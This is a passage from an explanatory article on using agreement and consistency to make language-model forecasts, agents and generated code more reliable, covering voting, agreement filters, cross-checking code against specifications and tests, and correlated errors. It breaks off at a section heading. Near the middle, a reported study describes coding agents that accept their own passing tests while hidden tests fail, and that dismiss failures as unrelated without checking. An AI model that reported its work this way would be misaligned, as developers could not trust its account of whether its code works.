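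So repair helps the original question only if the added forecast contains useful information. The results give a rough idea of how good the added forecasts were. A squared-error repair for Negation returns the midpoint between p and 1 − q, and the midpoint's squared error is never more than the average of the squared errors of p and 1 − q. If the repaired forecasts score 0.204 and the originals 0.185, the forecasts for the negated questions must score at least 0.223. ArbitrageForecaster uses a logarithmic penalty, so this bound doesn't strictly apply to it, but it suggests that GPT-4o mini forecast the negated questions worse than the originals, and not much better than answering 0.5 each time. A reworded question probably stays closer to the original, so repairing against it is more like averaging two attempts of similar quality.

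### Weighting people by their coherence

Work on human forecasters gives more encouraging results, though it uses coherence differently. Simple averaging requires every expert to be coherent and to answer every question. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* avoids this requirement with the coherent approximation principle, which replaces the experts' estimates with the nearest coherent set. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* applies the principle to nearly half a million estimates of events related to the 2008 US presidential election, from about 16,000 people. Adjusting the estimates with more weight on people who seemed more credible produced significantly more accurate pooled forecasts than adjusting them without weights. This comparison doesn't show how much the adjustment itself improved accuracy.

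Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, give more weight to people whose related forecasts are more coherent. Suppose Ana gives 0.8 to an event and 0.2 to its opposite, while Ben gives 0.4 and 0.9. The plain average for the event is 0.6. Ben's nearest coherent pair is 0.25 and 0.75, so adjusting his forecasts first lowers the average to about 0.53. Giving Ana three times Ben's weight then raises it to about 0.66, so adjustment and weighting can move the pooled forecast in opposite directions. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* describes both steps as beneficial in earlier work. The weighting needs no record of how well people have forecast before.

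Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) found support for two explanations of why coherence can go with accuracy. The first is that some tasks, such as combining pieces of evidence, have correct answers that depend on following the rules of probability. The second is that coherence can be a sign that someone knows the subject. But they also found that weighting by coherence sometimes reduces accuracy, especially in its most biased forms.

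Weighting can give better-informed forecasters more influence over a pooled forecast. ArbitrageForecaster used only one model, and its calculation did not account for whether that model was better at the original question or the added one.

### A supervisor that reads the reasoning

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried to supply that missing information. Their base forecaster was GPT-5.1 with web search. For each question, another model wrote its opposite, a series of broader and narrower versions and, where possible, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. GPT-5.1 forecast each question separately and gave its reasons. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 1, but the sum was typically off by about 0.2, so models later than those of 2024 can also be inconsistent.

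The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, as a supervisor. It takes the whole group of questions as input, with GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasons, and produces a new forecast for each question. The training penalty has three parts with nearly equal weights: the Brier score on questions with known outcomes, violations of the rules of probability, and the distance between the new forecasts and the originals.

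They tested the system on 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026 in ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting test. GPT-5.1 alone had a Brier score of 0.152. The table shows the percentage change in Brier score under different methods. The last column covers questions whose probabilities should add up to 1.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
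| Trained supervisor | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |

Of the two methods that removed every violation, one had the smallest gain in accuracy and the other was the only method that reduced it. Moving to the nearest consistent forecasts helped slightly, unlike Negation repair in the earlier study. Averaging ten runs helped more than twice as much. Averaging is also the fairer baseline for the supervisor, because forecasting the linked questions takes extra runs too. Against that baseline, the supervisor's advantage is about 3 percentage points.

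When Yuan and colleagues removed GPT-5.1's reasons from the supervisor's input, the improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as the improvement from using the nearest consistent forecasts. Most of the gain therefore depended on the evidence behind the forecasts, which a repair based only on the numbers doesn't use. The supervisor also learned from real outcomes, so the gain doesn't show what consistency pressure would do by itself.

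Asking for all the forecasts in one prompt may make them consistent with less computation. Andrews and Sarkar found that asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events together removed nearly all of its incoherence. Averaging five separate answers to each question made little difference, because 95% of the answers were the same each time the question was repeated. The researchers did not test whether the single prompt also made the forecasts more accurate.

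## Comparing repeated steps and repeated runs

Repeating a task and comparing the results is the simplest form of consistency pressure, because it needs no constraints, solver or linked questions. Machine-learning researchers have combined the outputs of several models for decades. The best-known version for language models is self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. They had a model reason through the same question several times, then took a majority vote over the final answers, ignoring differences in the reasoning. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) reports that this raised accuracy by 5 to 17 percentage points on arithmetic and common-sense questions. Researchers have since used majority votes to train models.

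*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) describes the conditions that favour voting. If agents make errors independently and each does slightly better than chance, the probability that the vote is wrong shrinks exponentially as the number of agents grows. When a task takes many steps, developers can compare several proposals for each step before the agent acts, or let several runs finish and compare the final answers.

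### Voting on every step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that takes a vote at every step. It was tested on Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more. The test allowed no wrong moves, and a model that gets 99% of its moves right on average makes its first mistake within about 100 moves.

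MAKER makes a separate call to the model for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The prompt leaves out the rest of the history, so it stays short and confused reasoning from one step doesn't carry over into the next.

For each step, MAKER collects responses until one answer leads every other by k votes. If k is 3 and the first three responses are identical, voting stops there. If they split two to one, voting continues until one answer is three ahead, for example at four to one. MAKER makes extra calls only on steps where the responses differ.

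To calculate how often the right answer wins, suppose that each response is right with probability p, that only one wrong answer is possible and that the responses are independent. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped version. Since every winning sequence has a losing counterpart of this kind, the overall odds of winning are the same, (p/(1 − p))^k to 1. This gives:

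probability that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The probability of completing a task without error is the accuracy of a single response raised to the power of the number of steps. The table compares single-response accuracies of 99% and 40%.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong step, p = 0.99 | Chance of a million steps without error, p = 0.99 | Chance of a right step, p = 0.4 |
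|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 40% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero | 31% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% | 23% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 16% |

With p at 0.99, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong step about 99 times rarer, so even a much longer task needs only a slightly larger k. A lead of three takes only about 3.06 responses per step on average, yet produces about a tenth as many wrong steps as a majority vote over five responses. With p at 0.4, voting makes each step more likely to be wrong, and a larger k increases the error rate further.

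Assuming a single wrong answer gives the worst case. If the wrong responses are spread over several answers, the right answer can win with less than half the votes. Meyerson and colleagues informally require that the model be likely to produce the right answer and that no wrong answer be more likely.

Voting on longer stretches of the task would take far more computation. When each step is right 99% of the time, an attempt at 100 consecutive steps is free of errors about 37% of the time, and an attempt at 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 tries. Matching answers also become rare, so the expected computation grows exponentially with the number of steps in each stretch.

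### The million-step run

The researchers used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that answers without a long reasoning phase. Its error rate was on the order of one step in a thousand, not much worse than that of the more advanced reasoning models they tried. They calculated that a lead of three would give it at least a 95% chance of finishing without error, and it completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

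MAKER also discards any response that breaks the required format or exceeds 750 tokens (words or word fragments) before it counts as a vote. The error rate rose to about one in ten once responses exceeded about 700 tokens. In one such response, the model overlooked the rule that only the top disk on a peg can move. It found three legal moves where there should have been one, then kept repeating its reasoning until it reached the length limit.

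Long responses were too rare to affect the average error rate much. Discarding them mattered more on the few steps where the model tended to repeat a mistake. If errors had been spread evenly across steps, the first two responses should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole run. There were many more such steps when long responses were kept and a program repaired bad formatting. The repairs had let answers from confused responses into the vote. MAKER's success therefore depended partly on a check that didn't rely on agreement between responses.

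One step still took 18 votes. The program listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in several responses the model read one list backwards and took disk 14 to be on top instead of disk 2. It then moved disk 13 onto disk 14. The sample responses from the two groups of wrong votes proposed this same move but gave different resulting positions, so MAKER counted them as different answers. This split probably helped the right answer win.

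Before the full run, the researchers checked whether errors were independent by running the model twice on the same 10,000 steps. No step went wrong both times. But at about one error per thousand steps, each run would have contained only around ten errors, so this check could easily miss a few steps where the model kept making the same mistake.

### What the puzzle made easy

The prompt included a complete strategy. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves that disk in place. Every step therefore had exactly one right answer, and a program could tell whether two answers matched. The researchers knew in advance what counted as a step and could measure p against known answers before choosing k.

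Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle without a language model. They chose the puzzle to test whether a model can carry out a plan, separately from whether it can devise one. If the plan were wrong, MAKER would carry it out just as reliably.

The Lisbon trip has little of this structure. Nobody gives the agent a rule for choosing its next action, and several flights may be suitable, so the votes could split among them with no winner. Two messages to the hotel may mean the same thing in different words. If the model misreads the requested date in the same way each time, all three votes will go to the wrong Friday.

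The researchers suggest using a model to decide whether two answers are equivalent, and having agents vote on how to divide the task. In a preliminary experiment, gpt-4.1-mini split multiplication problems into smaller ones and voted on how to split each problem, on the answers to the parts and on the combined result. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But multiplication has a single right answer, so this doesn't show that the method works on open-ended tasks.

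### Voting on complete runs, or abstaining

Mehta's study covers the more common situation, in which developers compare complete runs. It uses 200 questions from HotpotQA, which requires the agent to combine facts from two passages and ignore eight irrelevant ones. The agent could search for titles, retrieve a text and submit an answer. Mehta ran the agent ten times per question with each of four models, for a total of 8,000 runs. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all released before 2026.

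Each model averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different action sequences in ten runs of the same question. Accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions where a model used one or two sequences, and 41% to 65% where it used four or more. The gap was largest for Gemini (86.5% against 41.2%) and smallest for Llama (82.3% against 64.7%).

Mehta then used samples of these runs to compare a majority vote over three runs with an agreement filter, which answers only if all three runs give the same answer. The table shows accuracy on the questions answered.

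| Model | One run | Majority vote | Agreement filter | Coverage of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting raised accuracy by 0 to 2 points. The filter raised it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, at 54% to 62% coverage, but by only about 1 point for Gemini. Mehta concludes that agreement is more useful for deciding whether to answer than for choosing an answer.

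However, the two gains aren't directly comparable, because the vote answers every question and the filters decline some. For every 100 questions, Llama's filter gives about 47 correct answers and its vote gives about 76. The majority answer would have been right on 62% to 73% of the questions the filters declined.

More runs help voting somewhat. With ten runs, the gain from voting was 4.4 points for Llama, 2.0 for Claude and 0.9 for GPT-5, while Gemini became slightly less accurate. A stricter filter helps only a little more. Requiring five matching answers out of five raised GPT-5's accuracy to 90.2% but lowered its coverage to 48%.

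Mehta attributes the Gemini exception to a high ratio of consistent errors to correct answers reached by varied routes. The study's breakdown doesn't support this, because the ratio is higher for Claude and GPT-5, and both benefited from the filter. A better explanation may be that Gemini often reached the same wrong answer in different ways. Its three runs agreed on a wrong answer for about 17% of questions, but only 9% of questions had both a wrong majority answer and just one or two different action sequences. Comparing Gemini's actions would therefore reveal more errors than comparing its answers.

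### Consistent errors

On 5.5% to 10% of questions, depending on the model, the agent used only one or two action sequences and its most common answer was wrong. Neither voting nor filtering can correct these errors. They made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's, so the mistakes of Claude, the more accurate model, were harder to detect by repetition. Mehta suggests that voting helps less here than in the self-consistency experiments because an early wrong action, such as a search for the wrong person, can commit the rest of a run to a wrong answer.

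Theories of reliable agent networks do not always cover this problem. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik use an error-correcting code to model agents that check one another's work, but they assume that a check returns either a correct result or nothing. They state that their results do not cover confidently wrong messages or failures that several agents share.

Three runs also provide little information about any one question. An agent that gives its most common answer 60% of the time will give it in all three runs about 22% of the time. The filter's results are reliable as averages over many questions, but three matching answers to one question don't guarantee that the agent would keep giving that answer.

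### Whether consistency caused the accuracy

Hard questions could make an agent both less consistent and less accurate. To control for this, Mehta used the four models' average accuracy to sort the questions into 132 easy, 32 medium and 36 hard ones. The accuracy gap between consistent and inconsistent questions became much smaller. Among easy questions, it was 16.5 points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5, but slightly negative for Claude, which got nearly all of them right. Among medium questions, it was positive for every model, though some groups had as few as six questions.

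On the hard questions, three of the four models were less accurate when they were consistent. Some of this came from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct only if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it. For example, "Pasek and Paul" was marked wrong because the reference was "Pasek & Paul". Models were consistent on hard questions in 61 cases, and the rule marked 52 of these wrong. About 30% of those 52 were correct answers in different words, according to one person's classification, which no second person checked. When Mehta instead scored answers by the words they shared with the reference, consistent answers were 9 to 16 points more accurate for all four models.

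When difficulty was controlled for as a continuous measure, consistency still predicted accuracy for Gemini, predicted it only weakly for GPT-5 and Llama, and no longer predicted it for Claude. Most of the original gap therefore seems to reflect how hard the questions were.

This weakens the case for making agents more consistent to improve their accuracy, though the filter is no less useful, because a developer can decide when to abstain without knowing why the runs disagree. In a small, more direct test in the same study, Mehta lowered the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 0.7 to 0 on 20 questions. Claude went from 1.7 action sequences per question to 1.0 and Gemini from 2.2 to 1.0, but their accuracy stayed at 85% and 75%. Llama also became more consistent without becoming more accurate, and GPT-5 lost 2 points. GPT-4o, an older model that Mehta tested separately,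 gained 9 points, so the effect may depend on the model.

Agreement did identify failures better than the agents' stated confidence. Mehta measured how often each signal ranked a randomly chosen failure as more doubtful than a randomly chosen success, where guessing would score 50%. Behavioural consistency scored between 65% and 74% for the three models compared, and stated confidence scored between 48% and 55%. Combining the two was no better than consistency alone.

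### Which differences between runs matter

Action sequences can differ in the choice and order of tools, or in the details the agent gives them. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured these differences separately. The study ran six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending an email. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so all the variation across the 1,140 runs came from the models.

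Yagubyan compared the tool sequences much as Rabanser and colleagues compared the order of actions, and found an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1. The tools' inputs, or arguments, were less consistent, with an average overlap of 0.69. They varied most for ambiguous requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow."

Stable tool order predicted success. Combinations of model and task with a tool-order similarity of at least 0.90 succeeded in 90.2% of runs, while the rest succeeded in 61.2%. Variation in the tool arguments did not significantly predict failure. Much of it was harmless, like searching for "alice" instead of "Alice" in a contact list that ignores capitalization.

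The first result followed partly from the scoring. A run counted as correct only if it used every required tool, so skipping one both changed the sequence and made the run fail. The scoring for the ambiguous tasks was looser and accepted multiple strategies.

The evidence on arguments is also weaker than Yagubyan's description of the variation as "benign" suggests. There were at most 114 combinations of model and task, too few to rule out a modest relationship. The measure also weights every difference equally, although some matter far more than others. The travel date is an argument in the Lisbon task, so an agent that always searches for flights, checks the hotel and books both has a perfectly stable tool order even if it sometimes enters the wrong date. A developer would do better to compare the date, price and destination across runs and ignore the wording of searches.

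### How much of an agent's error is variable

Repetition can only expose errors that vary, so its value depends on how many of an agent's errors do. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tried to measure this. They divided error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence", which is different from incoherence in the formal sense.

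Suppose a run scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and an agent succeeds 60% of the time on every task. Its average squared error is 0.4, of which 0.4² = 0.16 is bias squared and 0.24 is variance, so variance's share of the error is 60%. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the rest has a variance share of zero. With this scoring, the variance share equals the chance that a failed attempt would succeed on a retry.

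Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, generally with at least 30 samples of each. Variation made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the *same* question. Variation again made up a larger share of the error in the longer attempts, even though their accuracy was similar. Differences between questions therefore can't fully explain the pattern, but the comparison doesn't show that longer reasoning causes variation, because a model may reason for longer when its answer was already uncertain.

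As the Qwen3 models got larger, the variable share fell on easy general-knowledge questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the results were noisy. The researchers still suggested that the failures of advanced systems will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This conclusion drew criticism. RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the measure has little to do with whether an AI system pursues goals coherently. A system that hardly ever fails would count as highly incoherent if its few errors were random, and a broken one that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. He also points out that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* objects that the main experiment, which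 groups questions by how much reasoning they received, can be interpreted in other ways. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

The research team accepted some of this in a reply to RobertM. They agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and conceded that some of their writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. The revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* changed "incoherence" in the abstract to "error-incoherence". Their revised blog post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and calls the result on longer tasks their most robust finding.

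RobertM's objections concern what the measure implies about dangerous AI, and they mostly don't affect its use for judging repetition. Still, a high share of variable error doesn't guarantee that voting will help. On multiple-choice questions, switching between two wrong answers counts as variance, but a vote would only pick one of them. This may be why Mehta found so little benefit from voting even though the agents' runs varied considerably.

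Hägele and colleagues also averaged o4-mini's answers to the science questions, in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias didn't change. For the agent with a 60% chance of success, averaging eight answers would cut the variance from 0.24 to 0.03 and the total error from 0.4 to 0.19, but averaging more answers could never bring the error below 0.16. A majority vote could remove almost all of the error, because the agent gives the right answer more often than the wrong one.

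The researchers warn that combining several attempts is often impractical for agents, because many actions can't be undone. But an agent buying a non-refundable ticket to Lisbon can still generate five proposed bookings, compare their dates and prices, and then buy one. MAKER similarly votes on each move before moving a disk.

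## Checking code, tests and specifications against one another

Voting compares several answers of the same kind, so it misses any mistake that every run repeats. With software, developers can compare different descriptions of one program, such as its code, a plain-language summary and a set of tests, and accept the program only if all the descriptions agree. A mistake in one will probably conflict with the others. But agreement is good evidence that the program is correct only if the descriptions don't share the same mistakes.

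### How Clover checks a program

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that compares three versions of each program: the code, a plain-language description and formal annotations. The annotations state what must be true before a function runs and what will be true afterwards. The researchers used Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier tries to prove that the code satisfies its annotations for every permitted input.

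One example is a function that returns the largest number in a list. The code keeps the largest value so far and replaces it whenever a larger one appears. The annotations require that the list not be empty, and that the result be at least as large as every value in the list and equal to one of them.

Clover first uses the prover to check the code against the annotations. It then runs five reconstruction tests. In each, GPT-4 is given one version and writes another from it, and Clover compares the result with the original. For example, GPT-4 writes annotations from the plain-language description alone, and the prover checks whether they are logically equivalent to the original annotations. A program must pass all six checks.

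Suppose the code has its comparison reversed, so it keeps the smallest value. Given 3, 7 and 5, it returns 3, and the prover rejects it because 3 is less than 7. Catching a subtler bug requires a reconstruction test. Suppose the code returns the largest value plus one, and the annotations don't say that the result must be in the list. The prover accepts the code, because 8 is at least as large as 3, 7 and 5. But GPT-4 would probably include the missing requirement when it wrote new annotations from the description, and the prover would then show that the two sets of annotations differ.

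Suppose a user asks for the largest change in the Lisbon fare this week, when the changes were +€12, −€40 and +€5. The user means the €40 drop, but the system takes "largest" to mean the highest number. The description, annotations and code all specify the maximum, so the function returns +€12 and the program passes all six checks. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Clover can't detect an edge case that all three versions miss. They expected this to be rare and hadn't seen it in their experiments, but they didn't test programs in which all three versions were wrong.

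### What each check caught

The researchers wrote 60 textbook programs and made four wrong variants of each, all designed to get past the prover. Clover rejected all 240 wrong variants. It accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs with one attempt at each check, and 52 with ten attempts at each, only one of which had to succeed. Most false rejections happened because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny.

The table shows the results with ten attempts. Its last column covers the 60 variants in which the researchers changed the code and annotations together but left the description correct.

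| Check | Method of comparison | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code against annotations | Prover | 60 | 0 |
| New code from annotations | Running both on five inputs | 57 | 27 |
| New annotations from description | Prover | 53 | 60 |
| New code from description | Running both on five inputs | 56 | 55 |
| New description from annotations | GPT-4's judgement | 60 | 27 |
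| New description from code | GPT-4's judgement | 60 | 40 |
| All six | | 52 | 60 |

Among the four checks that involve the description, the prover caught every wrong program and running the code caught nearly all of them, while GPT-4's judgement missed many. GPT-4 noticed contradictions between two descriptions but often overlooked added or missing details. However, a prover can only compare the statements it receives, and in every check except the first, GPT-4 wrote one of the two things being compared. Even an exact comparison could therefore miss GPT-4's misreadings.

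In a more realistic test, GPT-4 wrote both code and annotations from the descriptions, with 20 tries per program. Clover accepted a correct answer for 39 of the 60 programs and never accepted a wrong one. It also found six faulty programs among 33 that other researchers had translated by hand, though it rejected three correct ones. All these programs were short, and their descriptions, unlike most requests to an agent, were precise enough to determine every output.

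### Ranking programs by the tests they pass

Most developers write tests instead of formal annotations. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had a model write many solutions to a programming problem and, separately, many tests, each with an input and an expected output. CodeT groups the solutions that pass exactly the same tests, then chooses one from the group with the highest score:

score = number of solutions in the group × number of tests they pass

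In one example, the task is to square a number. Two solutions pass the same three tests, for a score of 6, and another passes four tests, for a score of 4. CodeT chooses one of the first two, even though the third passes more tests.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, CodeT raised the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 47.0% to 65.8%. Choosing the largest group of solutions with matching outputs, which is close to a majority vote, reached only 55.1%, so the tests' expected outputs added useful information. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) compares a newer technique with CodeT, and *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) adapts CodeT to discard bad tests.

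Chen and colleagues assumed that wrong solutions vary and rarely agree by chance. If four solutions and three tests were based on the same misreading of the task, they would score 12 (4 × 3) and beat two correct solutions that passed five tests, which would score 10 (2 × 5). CodeT always returns a program, whereas Clover can reject every candidate.

### Agents that test their own code

Coding agents now often write code and tests, run them and revise both, which can improve the code. In *TDD-Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent write the tests first, then change either the tests or the code when the code failed a test. They gave it 455 unfinished functions from existing projects and scored its work with the projects' own tests. With GPT-5-mini, it completed 78% of the functions correctly, against 61% for a widely used coding agent. The gains with two other models were between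 6 and 7 percentage points. It was already ahead after five rounds, when it had used about as much text as the other agent.

An agent's own tests can be a poor guide to whether its code is right. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten coding agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 73 tasks in which a software feature grows over several stages. Each agent extended its own earlier code, and hidden tests checked the new behaviour at every stage.

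The last tests that the agent ran passed in 74% of stages. Only 53% of those stages passed the hidden tests, so a developer who relied on the agents' tests would have been wrong to accept the code in 47% of them. Accepting every stage would have been almost as good, since 50% of all stages passed the hidden tests. The false-acceptance rate was 29% when the previous stage had passed and 76% when it had failed. In 95% of stages that followed a failure, agents overlooked the earlier error and kept building on faulty code.

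Covering more requirements helped only partly. Stages passed the hidden tests 55% of the time when the agent's checks covered every stated requirement, and 42% when they covered only some. A test can address a requirement but expect the wrong result. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages that failed the hidden tests even though the agent's own checks covered every requirement and passed. In all 60, the agent had the information it needed. The specification stated the first missed behaviour outright in 34 cases and implied it in 12, and the existing code implied it in the other 14.

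The agents also usually dismissed failures in their final tests as unrelated to their changes or older than them. They did so in 321 of 367 stages, but they had checked this by running the same test on the earlier code in only 23 of those 321.

Agents' tests can still be good at catching other kinds of error. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) measured how many deliberately planted bugs different test suites caught in Rust projects. Suites from three coding agents caught 65% to 75%, while human-written suites caught 54%. A planted bug makes the code differ from what the test's author expected, so it is easier to catch than a misreading that affects both the code and the test.

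*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends planting bugs, especially when one agent writes both the code and the tests, because a test that passes might also pass on wrong code. For example, a test that runs the maximum function on a list of two fives would still pass if someone reversed the comparison. Planting that bug would expose the weak test, but it wouldn't reveal that the user wanted the largest fare change, whether an increase or a decrease.

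### Programs that different people wrote

An older approach, N-version programming, is meant to avoid shared mistakes by having separate teams write the same program from one specification. The system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. If three versions each failed on one input in 1,000 and their failures were independent, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

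The best-known test of this assumption is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). In the experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

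The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs, but this happened on 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from the University of California failed on all of the same inputs. By chance, the two would have failed together less than once on average.

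About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

Knight and Leveson tested only one problem. They did not conclude that N-version programming never works, only that it may be less reliable than the theory predicts. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misrepresenting it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

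### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the same specification to agents built on 23 models, working in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial tests. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

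Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. They should have calculated the smallest circle containing three points, but instead calculated the circle passing through all three, which is much larger if the points are nearly in a line. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and across several agents.

Majority votes among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 per million inputs to 131. Ron and colleagues' figures show that voting did little to reduce failures from the shared mistake, although they take the overall reduction as strong evidence that the method is useful. The averages fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, so any group of three that included at least two of them failed on all 419. If so, the shared mistake caused an average of about 157 failures per program before voting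 and 131 per group afterwards. Voting removed almost all the other failures, over 90% of which came from one especially bad program.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages. A majority vote over five programs raised the average share of fully correct solutions from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Changing the model mattered much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

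Language models also share errors outside code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. Among 349 models tested on another set of questions, the rate was 42%, against 13% at random. Some of this overlap may come from especially tempting options or mistakes in the answer key.

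Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even across companies. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones. Still, the pattern suggests that choosing the most accurate models for a group may make their remaining errors harder to detect by comparing their outputs.

It also affects checks that rely on a model's judgement. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, this overrated models less accurate than the marker, especially those from the same company, because wrong answers they shared with the marker counted as correct. A second model's approval is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than it seems.

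Running the code avoids this problem only if the expected output comes from a reliable source. If the same agent supplies the expected output, the test can repeat the agent's misreading. For the fare function, the user could specify that changes of +€12, −€40 and +€5 should return −€40. A single run would then expose the error that all six of Clover's checks missed.

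## Keeping an agent's beliefs, plans and actions in line

Unlike code and its tests, which a checker can compare side by side, an agent's beliefs, plans and actions come one after another, and the facts can change in between. Suppose the agent arranging the Lisbon trip plans to put the traveller on the midnight train from the airport, then reads that the line closes early that night. Its plan no longer fits its beliefs, so one of them has to change. If the agent never revises its plan, the traveller will be left without a train, but it may never finish if it revises the plan after every new piece of information.

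### Beliefs, desires and intentions

In his influential 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention is more than a strong desire, because it commits a person to a plan. A traveller can want to spend Friday evening both at a conference dinner and at a concert across town, but can't sensibly intend to do both. Plans therefore have to be consistent with one another. They must also match the traveller's beliefs, since it makes no sense to plan to catch a train they believe isn't running. Plans also need some stability, so that once the traveller has settled on the dinner, they can stop comparing the options, buy a ticket and turn down anything that clashes with it.

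In the 1990s, the computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed this idea into a software design, the belief-desire-intention agent. Its beliefs are its information about the world, its desires are the goals it might pursue, and its intentions are the plans it has adopted. The agent repeatedly updates its beliefs with new information, considers its options, adopts some as intentions and carries out the next step.

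Rao and Georgeff distinguished three degrees of commitment. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up if it believes success is impossible. An open-minded agent gives up in that case or when it no longer has the goal. If the conference moved online and the user cancelled the request, travelling to Lisbon would still be possible, so only the open-minded agent would stop booking the trip.

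### How current agents apply the design

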